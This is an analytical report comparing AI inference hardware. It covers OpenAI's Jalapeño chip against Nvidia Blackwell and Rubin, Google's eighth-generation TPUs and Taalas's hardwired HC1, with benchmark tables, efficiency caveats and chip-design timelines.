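Jalapeño is an inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, it uses a systolic array of the same broad type as the TPU's. Its array can work on smaller matrices than a TPU's, so it should waste less time multiplying zeros when a model's dimensions don't fit the array evenly.

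The larger change is to how the chip accesses memory. A GPU's cores share a single complicated memory system, which data requests take a long time to cross. Programmers hide the delay by giving each core a lot of work at once, which is hard to do with few users. OpenAI's designers divided the cores and the HBM into slices and gave each group of cores a short path to its own slice of memory. Software places the weights and the key-value cache in the slice where the cores will need them. The designers also added a fast, separate network for the most common exchanges between cores that must combine results.

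The chip remains programmable. Richard Ho, who runs hardware at OpenAI, describes it as "not hard-coded for OpenAI models" in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. OpenAI's engineers have run the video game Doom on it.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives InferenceX results comparing Jalapeño with Nvidia Blackwell-generation racks on three open-weight models. The prompt and answer lengths match those in the Ironwood test. Each cell in the table gives Jalapeño's figure first and Nvidia's second. Throughput includes both prompts and answers and is divided by the chips' rated power.

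| | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia system | GB200 | GB300 | GB300 |
| Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | 85,448 / 44,960 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 18,195 / 11,862 |
| Shortest time for a whole request, in seconds | 1.03 / 1.80 | 1.65 / 5.99 | 1.56 / 5.31 |
| Fastest tokens per second for one user | 1,459 / 535 | 700 / 169 | 694 / 182 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt at Nvidia's fastest per-user speed | 22,935 / 427 | 12,258 / 118 | 6,744 / 120 |

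At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia system. It finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. At the highest per-user speed the Nvidia system could reach, Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt was 54 to 104 times as high.

#### How one test gives both 1.5 and 104

An operator can run either system anywhere between serving many users slowly and a few users quickly, and Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 depends on that choice. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 handles 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt at its most productive setting. At its fastest per-user speed, 169 tokens per second, it handles only 118 per kilowatt, because it serves so few people that most of the hardware sits idle. Jalapeño still handles 12,258 at that per-user speed, 38% below its own peak. Its lead is therefore 1.7-fold when each system runs at its peak and 104-fold at 169 tokens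 per second per user.

The ratio would have been much smaller if OpenAI had chosen a slightly slower speed, and there would have been no ratio at a faster one, because the GB300 could not have run at all. On Kimi K2.5, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the lead over the next best chip at a little more than ninefold at 100 tokens per second per user, compared with 1.5-fold at peak and 56-fold at 182 tokens per second.

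The 104-fold gain is measured at a GB300's top speed, which few operators would use because it means giving up 99% of the machine's throughput. The gain is 1.5 to 1.9 times for cheap tokens in bulk and 2.7 to 4.1 times for the speed of a single copy of the model. The shorter request times largely reflect this gain in speed, since writing the 1,000-token answer at 700 tokens per second takes 1.43 of the 1.65 seconds.

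#### What dividing by rated power does

Jalapeño has a power rating of 700 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying throughput per watt by these ratings gives throughput per chip. On DeepSeek R1, a Jalapeño chip peaks at about 13,700 tokens per second and a GB300 chip at about 16,500, so the Nvidia chip does 20% more work. On Kimi K2.5 it does 30% more. Jalapeño leads per chip only on GPT-OSS, where it beats the older GB200 by about 11%. OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, so it cares most about work per watt, but a company that could get only a fixed number of chips might prefer the GB300.

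Rated power also only roughly matches actual power. OpenAI measured Jalapeño drawing 550 watts or less in sustained use, so the gain per watt may be up to 27% larger than the table suggests. But OpenAI gives no measured draw for the Nvidia chips. The rating leaves out the CPUs and network switches. Shan and colleagues put a complete system of 128 Jalapeño chips at roughly 160 kilowatts, or 1,250 watts per chip. Jalapeño still led Blackwell almost everywhere when they compared the systems by the power a whole site needs.

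#### A harder baseline

For these comparisons, OpenAI switched off speculative decoding on both sides, although GPU operators often use it. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a harder comparison that OpenAI showed at a chip conference, with speculative decoding on only for the GB300. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt fell from 1.7 times to 1.5 times, and its lead in request time fell from 3.6 times to 2.2 times. OpenAI expects speculative decoding to make Jalapeño another three to five times faster per request, but it has published no Jalapeño results with it on.

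The GPT-OSS result has a weaker baseline than the other two. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that, for that model, OpenAI compared its chip with the older GB200 and published no figure for the GB300. The efficiency gain of 1.9, the largest of the three, is therefore probably a little high.

OpenAI also supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip answered a set of maths problems as accurately as Nvidia's chips did. They did not see results for agents that work through many steps with long, growing histories, which are harder to serve efficiently. This is a large gap, because OpenAI lists agents among the chip's main uses.

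### New transistors or a better design?

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". Blackwell uses an older TSMC process and an older generation of HBM than Jalapeño. Rubin, the Nvidia generation that began shipping in 2026, uses the same 3-nanometre process and HBM4 memory as Jalapeño. Since Rubin is also a GPU, its lead over Blackwell gives a rough idea of how much a chip gains just from being a generation newer.

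Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, compared results that the cloud company CoreWeave had published for an early Rubin rack with their own results for Blackwell. Running DeepSeek R1, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the Blackwell GB300 at per-user speeds up to 100 tokens per second, about four times as many at 200 and 5.4 times as many at 300. Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 on the same model was 1.7-fold at peak and also grew with speed, so much of that lead could come from advantages that Rubin shares.

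The manufacturing process probably accounts for the smaller part of a new generation's gain. *Defying Moore* modelled the whole step from 7 to 3 nanometres as a gain of only 1.45 times, because memory didn't speed up with the transistors. Rubin's HBM4 memory has 2.8 times the bandwidth of the GB300's memory, and Nvidia also doubled the work that each matrix unit does per clock cycle. No published test separates these effects for Rubin or Jalapeño.

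The size of Rubin's gain depends heavily on the baseline. Nvidia and CoreWeave advertised a tenfold lead at about 150 tokens per second per user, but they compared Rubin with GB200 results from 2025, which predate a year of software improvements. Ibarra and colleagues used results from July 2026 and got much smaller ratios. They also point out that Rubin's 5.4-fold lead at 300 tokens per second appears because the GB300 can barely run at that speed, the same effect that produced Jalapeño's figure of 104.

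MLPerf, a family of industry benchmarks, also shows gains over current GPUs. In November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin delivered over ten times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB300 on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, when an average user gets at least 50 tokens per second. Rubin delivered about 410 tokens per second per kilowatt against 37 for the GB300, though the Rubin results are provisional. The GB300 system met the speed target with only one request per chip (48 requests on 48 chips), while 32 Rubin chips served 1,024 requests.

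Other tests of the same two generations show far smaller gains. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that Rubin has 2.5 to 3.7 times the performance per GPU, but lists its power at 2,300 watts against the older GPU's 1,400, so the gain per rated watt is about 1.5 to 2.3 times. In training, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to two times the performance per GPU, or up to about 1.2 times per rated watt.

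Nvidia's marketing cites the high end of the range, such as the 30-fold gain on work by AI agents advertised in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). The widest spread comes from a single SemiAnalysis test, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. Rubin's throughput per dollar was up to 67 times the GB300's at 170 tokens per second, yet SemiAnalysis estimated that a gigawatt of Rubin would earn only 39% more than a gigawatt of the best GB300 setup. The 39% compares each generation near its most profitable setting, so it is a better guide to what an operator would gain overall.

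### Google's eighth-generation TPUs

Google announced the TPU 8t and 8i in April 2026. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar of Ironwood, Google's previous chip, in large-scale training. They claim that the 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood in inference, particularly when a large model must respond quickly, and that both chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt. These are Google's best cases, and Nvidia's Rubin had a similar gain in performance per watt over the GB300 at ordinary speeds.

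Much of the 8i's specialisation is in how its chips communicate. In a 1,024-chip system with Ironwood's grid-like wiring, a message may need 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. Google rewired the 8i so that it needs at most seven. It also added a circuit that combines results from different cores, which Google says cuts the delay from that step fivefold. These changes should help most at high per-user speeds, where waiting for other chips takes up much of the time.

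Google's 8t and 8i chips each do much less arithmetic per second than a Rubin GPU. Google lists peaks of 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for the 8t and 10.1 quadrillion for the 8i. In 2025 SemiAnalysis put a Rubin package, which joins two processor dies, at 33.3 quadrillion, or 2.6 times the 8t and 3.3 times the 8i. Google makes up some of the gap by linking as many as 9,600 8t chips in one system. These figures are not enough to compare the chips' efficiency, because Gupta and Mugazambi give no power rating.

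News reports differ on which process TSMC uses to make the two chips, and Gupta and Mugazambi don't name one. Tom's Hardware reports the 3-nanometre family, while The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports 2 nanometres. The Next Web's article also conflicts with Google's specifications elsewhere. It gives the 8t more memory stacks than the 8i, but Google lists less memory for the 8t. It also gives the 8t about 30% more memory bandwidth than Ironwood, but Google's figure is about 11% below Ironwood's. The 3-nanometre report is therefore safer to rely on, and it would put the new TPUs in the same manufacturing generation as Rubin and Jalapeño.

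Ibarra and colleagues expect the 8i to compete with Rubin, partly because, unlike Ironwood, it can calculate in 4 bits. They had not yet tested the chip when they made this forecast.

### Against the best GPU of the same year

Jalapeño and Rubin use the same manufacturing process and generation of memory, so comparing them comes closest to isolating what specialisation adds. Shan and colleagues put one Rubin die at 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, at 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño's single die performs 13.4 quadrillion at 700 watts. Its peak arithmetic per watt ranges from roughly equal to Rubin's to about 26% higher.

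Jalapeño has a clearer advantage in memory bandwidth. It reads 15.4 terabytes per second, compared with SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure of 20.5 for a whole Rubin package. Jalapeño has nearly twice the bandwidth per watt of Rubin at Rubin's lower power setting of 1,800 watts. This should matter more than arithmetic performance, because memory limits how quickly a model generates tokens. But chips rarely achieve their full bandwidth. ServeTheHome reports that the memory of 128 Jalapeño chips could in theory support 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding, and OpenAI acknowledges that the real system falls well short of that.

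Shan and colleagues report that, in measured results, Jalapeño without speculative decoding produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin with it. The two were almost equal on output tokens per dollar, even though Broadcom's profit margins are lower than Nvidia's. Jalapeño reached about 700 tokens per second for one user on DeepSeek R1, twice the highest speed for which Ibarra and colleagues report a Rubin result. Speculative decoding should widen Jalapeño's lead if it works as well on Jalapeño as it does on GPUs.

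These comparisons rest on early results from companies with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI supplied the Jalapeño figures, and CoreWeave, which sells access to Nvidia's hardware, supplied the Rubin figures from a pre-production rack. The software was immature in both cases. Rubin racks were already reaching customers in August 2026, when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues expect most of Jalapeño's production towards the end of 2027, and by then Nvidia will have had another year to tune Rubin.

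For inference, the best programmable specialised chips seem to deliver between one and about two times as many tokens per watt or per dollar as the best GPU of the same year. Ironwood's gain came mostly from its price, and a GB300 rack with better software could erase it. Jalapeño's efficiency gain looks real, but how large it would be against a mature Rubin is unknown. Speed per user may improve more, perhaps to twice Rubin's so far.

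There is less evidence for training. Google compares the 8t only with Ironwood, and Nvidia was the only company with results on every test in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training. None of this contradicts the forum reader's bet on a speedup of less than 10-fold. The published ratios above ten were measured at speeds the older GPU could barely reach, or come from comparisons with older software.

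## Chips built for a single model

The chips compared so far read a model's weights from memory repeatedly. In February 2026 Taalas, a startup in Toronto, unveiled HC1, a chip with the weights built into its circuits. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and Taalas says it generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. Reading 8 billion weights from memory 17,000 times a second, even at 4 bits each, would take 68 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about nine times what Google's Ironwood has.

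### How a weight becomes wiring

A foundry builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. It prints each layer through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. The pattern can store data. In a simple read-only memory, each bit depends on whether a wire connects to a transistor, so it can't be changed after the chip is made.

HC1 stores its weights in a memory of this kind. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor both stores a 4-bit weight and does the associated multiplication. He calls this "a clever trick" and won't explain it. HC1's 53 billion transistors are consistent with the claim, since ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit and would need 192 billion just to store 8 billion 4-bit weights.

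*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to replace multipliers with wiring. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the circuit has one region for each value. Each input is wired to the region that matches its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by that value once.

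Suppose the inputs are 5, 6, 7 and 8 and their weights are 3, 2, 3 and 2. An ordinary chip does four multiplications, 5×3 + 6×2 + 7×3 + 8×2 = 64. The hardwired circuit sends 5 and 7 to the region for 3, and 6 and 8 to the region for 2. It adds the inputs in each region, then calculates 3×12 + 2×14 = 64. In gpt-oss-120B, the model that Liu and colleagues chose, each result combines 2,880 inputs, so 2,880 multiplications become 16. The circuit needs no memory for the weights, because the route of each wire determines which weight applies.

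HC1 keeps its key-value cache, which changes as the model runs, in ordinary on-chip memory. The same memory holds low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. A typical matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. An adapter might add two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with 131,072 weights in total, less than 1% as many. The chip runs the input through the fixed matrix and through the two thin ones, then adds the results, so a customer can tune the model without changing its fixed weights. *ROMA* (2025), a research design for running models on small devices, had already proposed storing the fixed weights in read-only memory and the cache and adapters in ordinary memory.

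The changeable memory is probably HC1's tightest limit. Llama 3.1 8B caches 65,536 numbers for every token of text. If all the transistors that don't hold weights were ordinary memory, HC1 could store a little under a gigabyte, enough for about 14,000 tokens at one byte per number. The true capacity at that precision must be lower, because some of those transistors do other work, and all the users of a chip would share it. A commenter on Hacker News similarly found the chip interesting for work that needs less than 10,000 tokens of context. AI agents often build up much longer histories.

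### 74 times the speed, about five times the efficiency

HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, about as large as one chip can be, and TSMC makes it on a 6-nanometre process. Bajic says one card draws about 200 watts. A server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts and needs no liquid cooling. The chip also needs no HBM or advanced packaging.

heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* lists the speeds that other hardware reaches on the same model. The H200 is an Nvidia GPU from the generation before Blackwell.

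| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | HC1's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | 74× |
| Groq | 609 | 28× |
| SambaNova | 916 | 19× |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | 8.8× |
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | |

The H200 figure comes from Nvidia, and the next three come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Taalas measured HC1 in its own laboratory, but anyone can try the chip through a public chatbot. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens per second from it. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds, or 15,651 tokens per second by the chatbot's own count. The chip is therefore nearly as fast as advertised. No outsider seems to have measured its power use.

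HC1's 74-fold lead is not far from the forum commenter's guess that fully fixed silicon could be 100 times faster. Its lead over Cerebras, which already serves OpenAI's models, is just under 10-fold. The forum reader's bet on a speedup of less than 10-fold therefore holds against HC1 only if Cerebras counts as hardware that major AI companies use.

The energy saving is much smaller than the gain in speed. Taalas doesn't compare HC1 with a GPU serving many people at once, which is how operators normally run GPUs. The closest figure is an Nvidia result, cited by a commenter in the Hacker News discussion, of about 12,000 tokens per second from one H200 running an 8-bit version of Llama 2, an older Meta model. The commenter thought the GPU was probably serving 100 or more requests together. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion weights, so the test model was either slightly smaller than HC1's or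 larger. Nvidia rates the H200 at 700 watts.

| | H200, one user | H200, about 100 users | HC1, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each user | 230 | 120 | 17,000 |
| Tokens per second in total | 230 | 12,000 | 17,000 |
| Power, watts | 700 | 700 | 200 |
| Tokens per joule | 0.33 | 17 | 85 |

HC1 produces about 260 times as many tokens per joule as a GPU serving one user, but only five times as many as a busy GPU. Each of HC1's users still gets tokens about 140 times as fast as users of the busy GPU. The energy saving is smaller against a busy GPU because HC1 saves energy by not having to read the weights, and batching already removes most of the energy a GPU uses per token for those reads. In the earlier energy table for a model of this size, eliminating the reads saves over 99% of the energy with one user but only 57% with a hundred.

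The fivefold figure could be too high or too low. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the model, gives about 250 watts per card, which would make the gain fourfold. But 250 watts is a tenth of the server's total, so it may include the CPUs, which the H200's rating leaves out. The GPU was also using 8-bit weights, and would have used less energy with HC1's smaller ones. On the other hand, TSMC makes the H200 on a newer process than HC1. Taalas has also published only a one-user speed. If HC1 can process one user's token in the model's early layers while processing another's in the later ones, its total output may be well above 17,000 tokens per second.

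Bajic claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 is nearly ten times faster than the current state of the art, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports the claim as 73 times the speed of an H200 at one-tenth the power. Together, those two figures would imply a 730-fold reduction in energy per token, far more than even the one-user comparison supports.

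The gain in cost is smaller still. AI Central's *Hardwired* puts HC1 at 0.75 cents per million tokens and Nvidia's Blackwell at roughly 2 cents on comparable open models, a 2.7-fold difference. The Kaitchup rates HC1 as 13 times cheaper than Cerebras, but it compares Taalas's estimate of its own costs with the price Cerebras charges customers.

The speed would still matter for a model that thinks for 10,000 tokens before answering, which takes 43 seconds at 230 tokens per second and 0.6 seconds at 17,000. The Kaitchup suggests using the saved time to improve accuracy, by letting the model reason for longer or generating several answers and choosing the best.

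### Fitting a large model

Llama 3.1 8B is so small that a compressed version runs, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi hobby computer. DeepSeek R1, the open-weight model in OpenAI's Jalapeño tests, has 671 billion weights. Zuhair's *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon* reports that Taalas told reporters 30 of its chips could run R1 at 12,000 tokens per second for each user, while Jalapeño ran it at 700 in OpenAI's tests.

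At HC1's density of 8 billion weights per chip, R1's 671 billion weights would need 84 chips. Paresh Kharya, who runs products at Taalas, told The Next Platform that the second generation, HC2, would hold up to 20 billion weights per chip. The table assumes that every chip is as large as HC1.

| | Weights per chip | Chips for R1 | Silicon, square millimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | 8 billion | 84 | 68,460 |
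| HC2, as planned | 20 billion | 34 | 27,710 |
| Taalas's claim for R1 | 22.4 billion | 30 | 24,450 |

The claim therefore requires chips 2.8 times as dense as HC1 and about 12% denser than planned for HC2. Zuhair describes the 30-chip system as something Taalas had already done, but The Kaitchup, whose author is better placed to know, calls the result a simulation. The same simulation puts the cost at 7.6 cents per million tokens, ten times the small model's cost.

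A newer manufacturing process would supply some of the extra density, and storing fewer bits per weight would supply more. Researchers have gone furthest with ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *BitROM* that conventional circuits that compute inside read-only memory would need more than 100,000 square millimetres for a 7-billion-weight Llama model. Their design stores two ternary weights in each transistor. *TOM* (2026) replaces the memory's regular grid with logic circuits that output only the non-zero weights, so the zeros take up no area. Both methods need a model that works well with ternary weights, and few developers release one. Taalas is instead using more bits per weight, going from mostly 3-bit weights in HC1 to 4-bit weights in HC2, because of the quality problems described below.

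To keep this speed up across 30 chips, the links between them will have to be very fast. At 12,000 tokens per second, a token has 83 microseconds to pass through all the chips in turn, or 2.8 microseconds for each one, including the trip to the next. Epoch AI's figure for one common exchange between H100 GPUs was 30 microseconds, though passing a result to a single neighbour is simpler and can be much quicker. The Next Platform says an ordinary PCI Express connection has enough bandwidth, since little data passes between cards, but for one user the delay of each trip matters more than the amount of data.

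R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. An idle expert takes up some memory on a GPU, but on a hardwired chip it takes up processor silicon that does nothing else, so the operator needs enough users to keep the different experts busy. Harold's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* describes a proposal by the commentator Yao Jinxin to hardwire only the experts and leave the key-value cache and everything else that changes to a GPU. That would ease HC1's memory limit, but every token would have to travel back and forth between the two kinds of chip.

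Liu and colleagues give the most detailed published design for a larger model, gpt-oss-120B. They put the model's weights in the wiring, which takes 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres. A separate small multiplier for each weight would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon at 5 nanometres and more than 200 different sets of masks, at a cost of over $6 billion. The design confines the weights to four upper metal layers, where the wires are wide enough for cheaper masks. All 16 chips can then share 60 of their 70 mask layers, including the most expensive ones. Liu and colleagues estimate that the first version would cost $184 million and each later change of weights $44.3 million.

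The designers predict 249,960 tokens per second and 36 tokens per joule, which they put at 5,555 times the speed and 1,047 times the energy efficiency of an H100. The speed ratio implies an H100 producing only 45 tokens per second, roughly what it might give a single user. OpenAI's Jalapeño tests provide a more realistic baseline. In them, a Blackwell GB200 running the same model handled 44,960 tokens per second per kilowatt, or 45 per joule. About a ninth of those were output tokens, so it wrote about 5 tokens per joule while also reading eight prompt tokens for each. On that basis the hardwired design would be about seven times as efficient, or less if its 36 tokens include prompts. This is close to the estimate for HC1. However, nobody has built the hardwired chips, and the GB200 has better transistors than an H100.

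### The cost of a model that can't change

HC1 uses 3 bits for some weights, which allows only eight values, and 6 bits for others. Taalas chose its own 3-bit format because the industry had not settled on a standard when the design began. Bajic concedes that the chip gives worse answers than a GPU running the same model. The Kaitchup's author, who worked on evaluating it, writes that the compression "clearly impacts model quality". heise online doubts that the chip would handle anything harder than simple conversation well. Part of HC1's lead in speed and energy therefore comes from running a slightly worse model.

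Like any hardwired chip, HC1 cannot be used for training, and each new model needs new chips. Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each model and says it can go from finished weights to working cards in two months, far less than an ordinary chip design takes. If a model were spread over 30 chips, each would hold different weights, so the model would need 30 different pairs of layers and the operator would have to stock spares of all 30 chips.

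Whether a chip built for one model is worthwhile depends on how long people keep using that model. Kharya says training a model costs about 100 times as much as getting chips made for it, which would mean $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. If the chips save 1.25 cents per million tokens, as the comparison with Blackwell suggests, they have to produce 800 trillion tokens to recover the $10 million. One HC1 running continuously produces about 540 billion tokens a year, so recovering the money in a year would take about 1,500 cards. If a better model arrives after three months, recovering it by then would take about 6,000. A large operator could easily run that many cards, but would then be left with hardware that runs only a model it no longer wants.

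AI Central argues that businesses keep a model for months or years once they have built products around it and checked its behaviour. The Next Platform adds that many users complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Liu and colleagues calculate that replacing the weights every year would cut their design's advantage in throughput per dollar over H100 clusters from 12.65-fold to 8.57-fold, though that calculation assumes the same slow H100. These arguments are strongest for routine, high-volume services and weaker for a developer that wants its most capable model to run as fast as possible, since that model is likely to go out of date soonest. HC1 appeared about 19 months after Llama 3.1.

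AMD (2026), Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. Harold thinks this removes much of the risk Taalas faced alone, when it had to guess which model would still matter by the time its chips arrived, because AMD can hardwire the stable parts of a customer's work and run the rest on GPUs. Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests that the two-month turnaround may matter more than HC1's speed. Nobody outside Taalas has confirmed that turnaround for a second model.

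AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions, according to the Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale. Taalas had planned to deploy a leading model on HC2 this winter, but neither company appears to have released the chip, and the published speeds for anything larger than Llama 3.1 8B still come from simulations.

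## How long a new chip takes and what it costs

Taalas can promise new cards in two months because it starts from a finished design. A company starting a new design has to go through every stage, which usually takes at least two and a half years from first sketch to mass production.

### From sketch to silicon

Engineers start with the architecture. They decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have and how data will travel between them, and they test these choices on a simulator. OpenAI's simulator predicts the performance of its Jalapeño chip to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues.

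Logic designers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what every circuit does in each clock cycle. Software translates this code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that do simple jobs such as combining two bits.

Verification engineers look for mistakes in the code, mostly by simulating the chip. They can't test every possible input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to check them all. Engineers therefore test the cases most likely to fail, and use mathematical proofs for some circuits.

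In physical layout, engineers place the cells on the silicon and draw the wires between them. Every signal has to arrive before the next tick of the clock. Moving a circuit to help one late signal can make another one late, so engineers adjust the layout many times, a process they call timing closure. When the design passes every check, the company sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

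The foundry makes the masks and builds up the wafers layer by layer. Packaging then joins each processor to its memory. The first chips go to a laboratory, where engineers look for faults and get software running. If they find a serious fault, they have to correct the design and tape it out again.

Companies rarely publish the length of each stage, so the times below are rules of thumb for a large, advanced chip.

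| Stage | Rough time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3–6 months | Computation and judgement |
| Logic design and verification | 9–15 months | Computation |
| Physical layout | 6–9 months, mostly overlapping with logic design | Computation |
| Masks | 2–6 weeks | Physical |
| Wafer processing | 3–4 months | Physical |
| Packaging and factory tests | 1–2 months | Physical |
| First tests in the laboratory | 2–6 months | Both |
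| Correction and second tape-out, if needed | 4–8 months | Both |
| Increasing production | 6–12 months | Physical |

The estimates for the whole design period agree more closely. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the typical time to design an ASIC from scratch at 1.5 to 2 years. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* gives 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out, and describes that as fast for a leading accelerator.

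### Jalapeño's calendar

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had taken Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, but both figures can be right because they start at different points.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring a chip team |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architecture concept |
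| About February 2025 | Logic design begins |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Laboratory tests begin |
| June 2026 | OpenAI shows the chip and says samples are running |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes results while the foundry makes a revised version |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output arrives |

Shan and colleagues count from when OpenAI began hiring. The shorter count, which ServeTheHome reports from OpenAI's talk at a chip conference, starts with the first RTL and so leaves out the hiring and the architecture work. The team was small during those months, with about 20 engineers in October 2024 according to Fortune (2024), citing Reuters. OpenAI had also considered building its own factories but dropped the idea because of the cost and the time.

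A new chip typically takes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out, and Jalapeño took about a year. OpenAI therefore seems to have saved between six months and a year, which is a lot, though less than the headline figure of nine months suggests. A summary line in OpenAI's announcement also wrongly describes the nine months as going from design "to production", when by the announcement's own account production was still to come.

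The time after tape-out has been longer. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that engineers had spent only three months testing the actual chips, which suggests the chips arrived around May, six months after tape-out. ServeTheHome reported from the talk that OpenAI's coding model was running on the chip in "early 2026", which is hard to reconcile with a May arrival. May looks more likely, since Reuters reported in February 2025 that a finished chip normally arrives about six months after tape-out unless the customer pays extra.

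As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that Jalapeño was serving customers, and large-scale deployment doesn't seem to have started. Hock Tan, who runs Broadcom, told analysts in June that it had delivered silicon and was "on track for production late 2026", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In August OpenAI was still testing whether the chip was ready for production, but planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. It expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). In September Tan said that shipments would continue, SiliconANGLE reports. On 1 December, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* described talks about installing some 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that still needed billions of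 dollars in loans.

### What Broadcom brought

OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom turned it into a layout that a foundry could manufacture. Broadcom also supplied the Tomahawk chips that connect the processors, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. A new company doing all of this itself would have needed to hire several more teams.

Broadcom also had designs to reuse. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom carries its own logic from one customer's chip to the next, so its engineers don't need to design and check every part again. Parts such as high-speed links and memory connections are well suited to reuse, since every accelerator needs them and customers gain little from custom versions. Neither company has said how much of Jalapeño came from earlier projects.

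Futurum Group gives much of the credit to Broadcom's packaging, and points to a platform for stacking processor dies that Broadcom launched in December 2024. Broadcom's ten years of packaging Google's TPUs seem more relevant, because Jalapeño has a single large compute die with memory beside it, and the photographs that Tom's Hardware studied show no sign of stacking.

OpenAI's speed is hard to match without a partner like this. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer but have yet to succeed.

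### What AI shortened

OpenAI says its own models helped the team move faster by shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, says engineers launch hundreds of AI agents overnight. Each one runs the design software, reads the logs, works out what went wrong, changes some settings and tries again. Engineers can do all of these steps themselves, but they need sleep and can read only a limited number of logs in a day.

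Nobody has published a figure for how many months the agents saved. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development times in half, but that total includes any time Broadcom saved. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* summarises a more modest claim from October 2025. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models found improvements that would have taken people weeks, but he didn't think any of them were beyond human designers. Weeks saved on individual circuits could still add up if the rest of the project was waiting for those circuits.

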